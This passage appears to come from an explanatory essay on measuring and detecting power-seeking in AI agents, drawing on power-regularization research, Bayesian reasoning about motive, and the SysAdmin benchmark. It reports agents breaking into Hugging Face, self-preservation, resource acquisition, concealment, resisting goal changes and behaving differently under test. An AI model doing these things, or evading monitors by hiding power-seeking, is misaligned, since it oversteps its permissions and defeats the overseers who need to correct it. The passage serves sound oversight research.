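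A detector could instead base the amount of control it allows on the task. It would compare the plans that complete the task about equally well, find the one that gives the agent the least control, and count only the control beyond that as excess. Suppose a program repairing a web page would succeed 95 per cent of the time with its ordinary account and 96 per cent of the time with the administrator's password. Most of the control that comes with the password is then excess. If the ordinary account worked only half the time, the password would be much easier to justify. Someone still has to decide how much extra control a given increase in the success rate justifies.

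Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, build a similar trade-off into the training of agents that work together. They define one agent's power over another as how much it could lower the other's expected reward with a single hostile action. Each agent then maximises its task reward minus λ times the power others have over it.

Suppose two agents each earn 3 if they cooperate closely, but either can reduce the other's reward to 0. An agent can instead choose a safer action that earns 2 and leaves the other with no power over it. If the penalty is λ times the amount by which the other agent could reduce its reward, close cooperation is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers the safer action if λ is above ⅓.

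Li and Dennis tested the idea on two simulated cooks. The cooks make the most soup if one of them uses a shared pot, but the other can then ruin that soup by adding the wrong ingredient. Each cook also has a private pot further away. Penalizing power reduced the cooks' task reward by 10 per cent, from 104.9 to 94.4, and the power each had over the other by about 60 per cent. Li and Dennis apply the penalty in every state, including those reached only after an agent has misbehaved. If they applied it only at the start, the other agents would stop guarding against a partner once it had misbehaved.

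This measure isn't neutral, because it depends on the reward of the agent at risk. That suits an observer who wants to protect particular people or systems. But it doesn't measure how much control an agent has over everything else, and it assigns an agent zero power if all its actions are equally bad for the agent at risk.

Li and Dennis's more reliable algorithm also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and try a different action. Attainable utility preservation likewise needs a model to account for delayed effects. An observer can reset a test environment but can't reset a company's live network, along with its customers and administrators, and so has to predict what would have happened otherwise. A program's measured gain is only as reliable as that prediction.

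### Evidence of motive

Even a large gain in control that the task didn't require may have an innocent or unexpected explanation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test they were taking would score them. The fact that an agent gained access therefore doesn't by itself show what the access is for.

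An action is evidence that an agent is seeking control if agents seeking control take it more often than other agents do. Suppose a monitor initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a program is seeking control. If the task calls for the password, perhaps three quarters of ordinary programs fetch it, as does every program seeking control. Seeing the program fetch it then raises the probability only to 1.3 per cent. If the task doesn't call for the password, perhaps only 2 per cent of ordinary programs fetch it, compared with 60 per cent of those seeking control. Seeing the program fetch it then raises the probability to 23 per cent, even though the password gives the program the same control in both cases.

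The observer can learn more by changing the situation. If the program seeks the password because of the control it brings, it should stop seeking it after learning that the password no longer opens anything, whereas a program that collects every file it finds would continue. The observer can also make the program give something up to get the password, and see how much it will give up. If the program seeks control only to complete its task, it should stop when the task no longer requires control. If it continues, it may have another goal or value control for its own sake. A program that recognises the test could behave differently, so these experiments work best when it can't tell them from ordinary work.

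No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test a measure of control as a detector of power-seeking in language-model agents. The closest is work on effective empowerment by Song and colleagues, who suggest using their estimates for preliminary screening. But their login experiment didn't compare agents seeking power with agents that merely needed to log in, and a test of a detector would have to make that comparison.

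Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, study power-seeking directly, without a measure of control. They put language models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and look for five kinds of behaviour: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment and strategic concealment. They count behaviour as power-seeking only if it goes beyond what the task requires. Another language model judges what the agents did, and Azarm and Wei correct for its bias using human-labelled cases.

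The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent across models. When the instructions explicitly told the agents to seek power, the method detected it every time, so the judge can recognise open power-seeking. An agent that hides its power-seeking would be a harder test.

The low rates also depend on what counts as power-seeking. Azarm and Wei treat resistance to goal changes separately from power-seeking, and found it to be the more pronounced failure. Tarsney, however, lists goal preservation among the standard examples of instrumental convergence, and says that many or all of these examples can be classed as power-seeking.

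Researchers could use a benchmark like this to test the measures of control. They could calculate the gain in control from each action in the simulated computer, subtract what the task required, and check whether the remaining gain picks out the cases that people labelled as power-seeking. They would also need many ordinary cases, because power-seeking is rare. If 2 per cent of runs involve power-seeking, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 10 per cent of the other runs, only about one in six flagged runs involves power-seeking.
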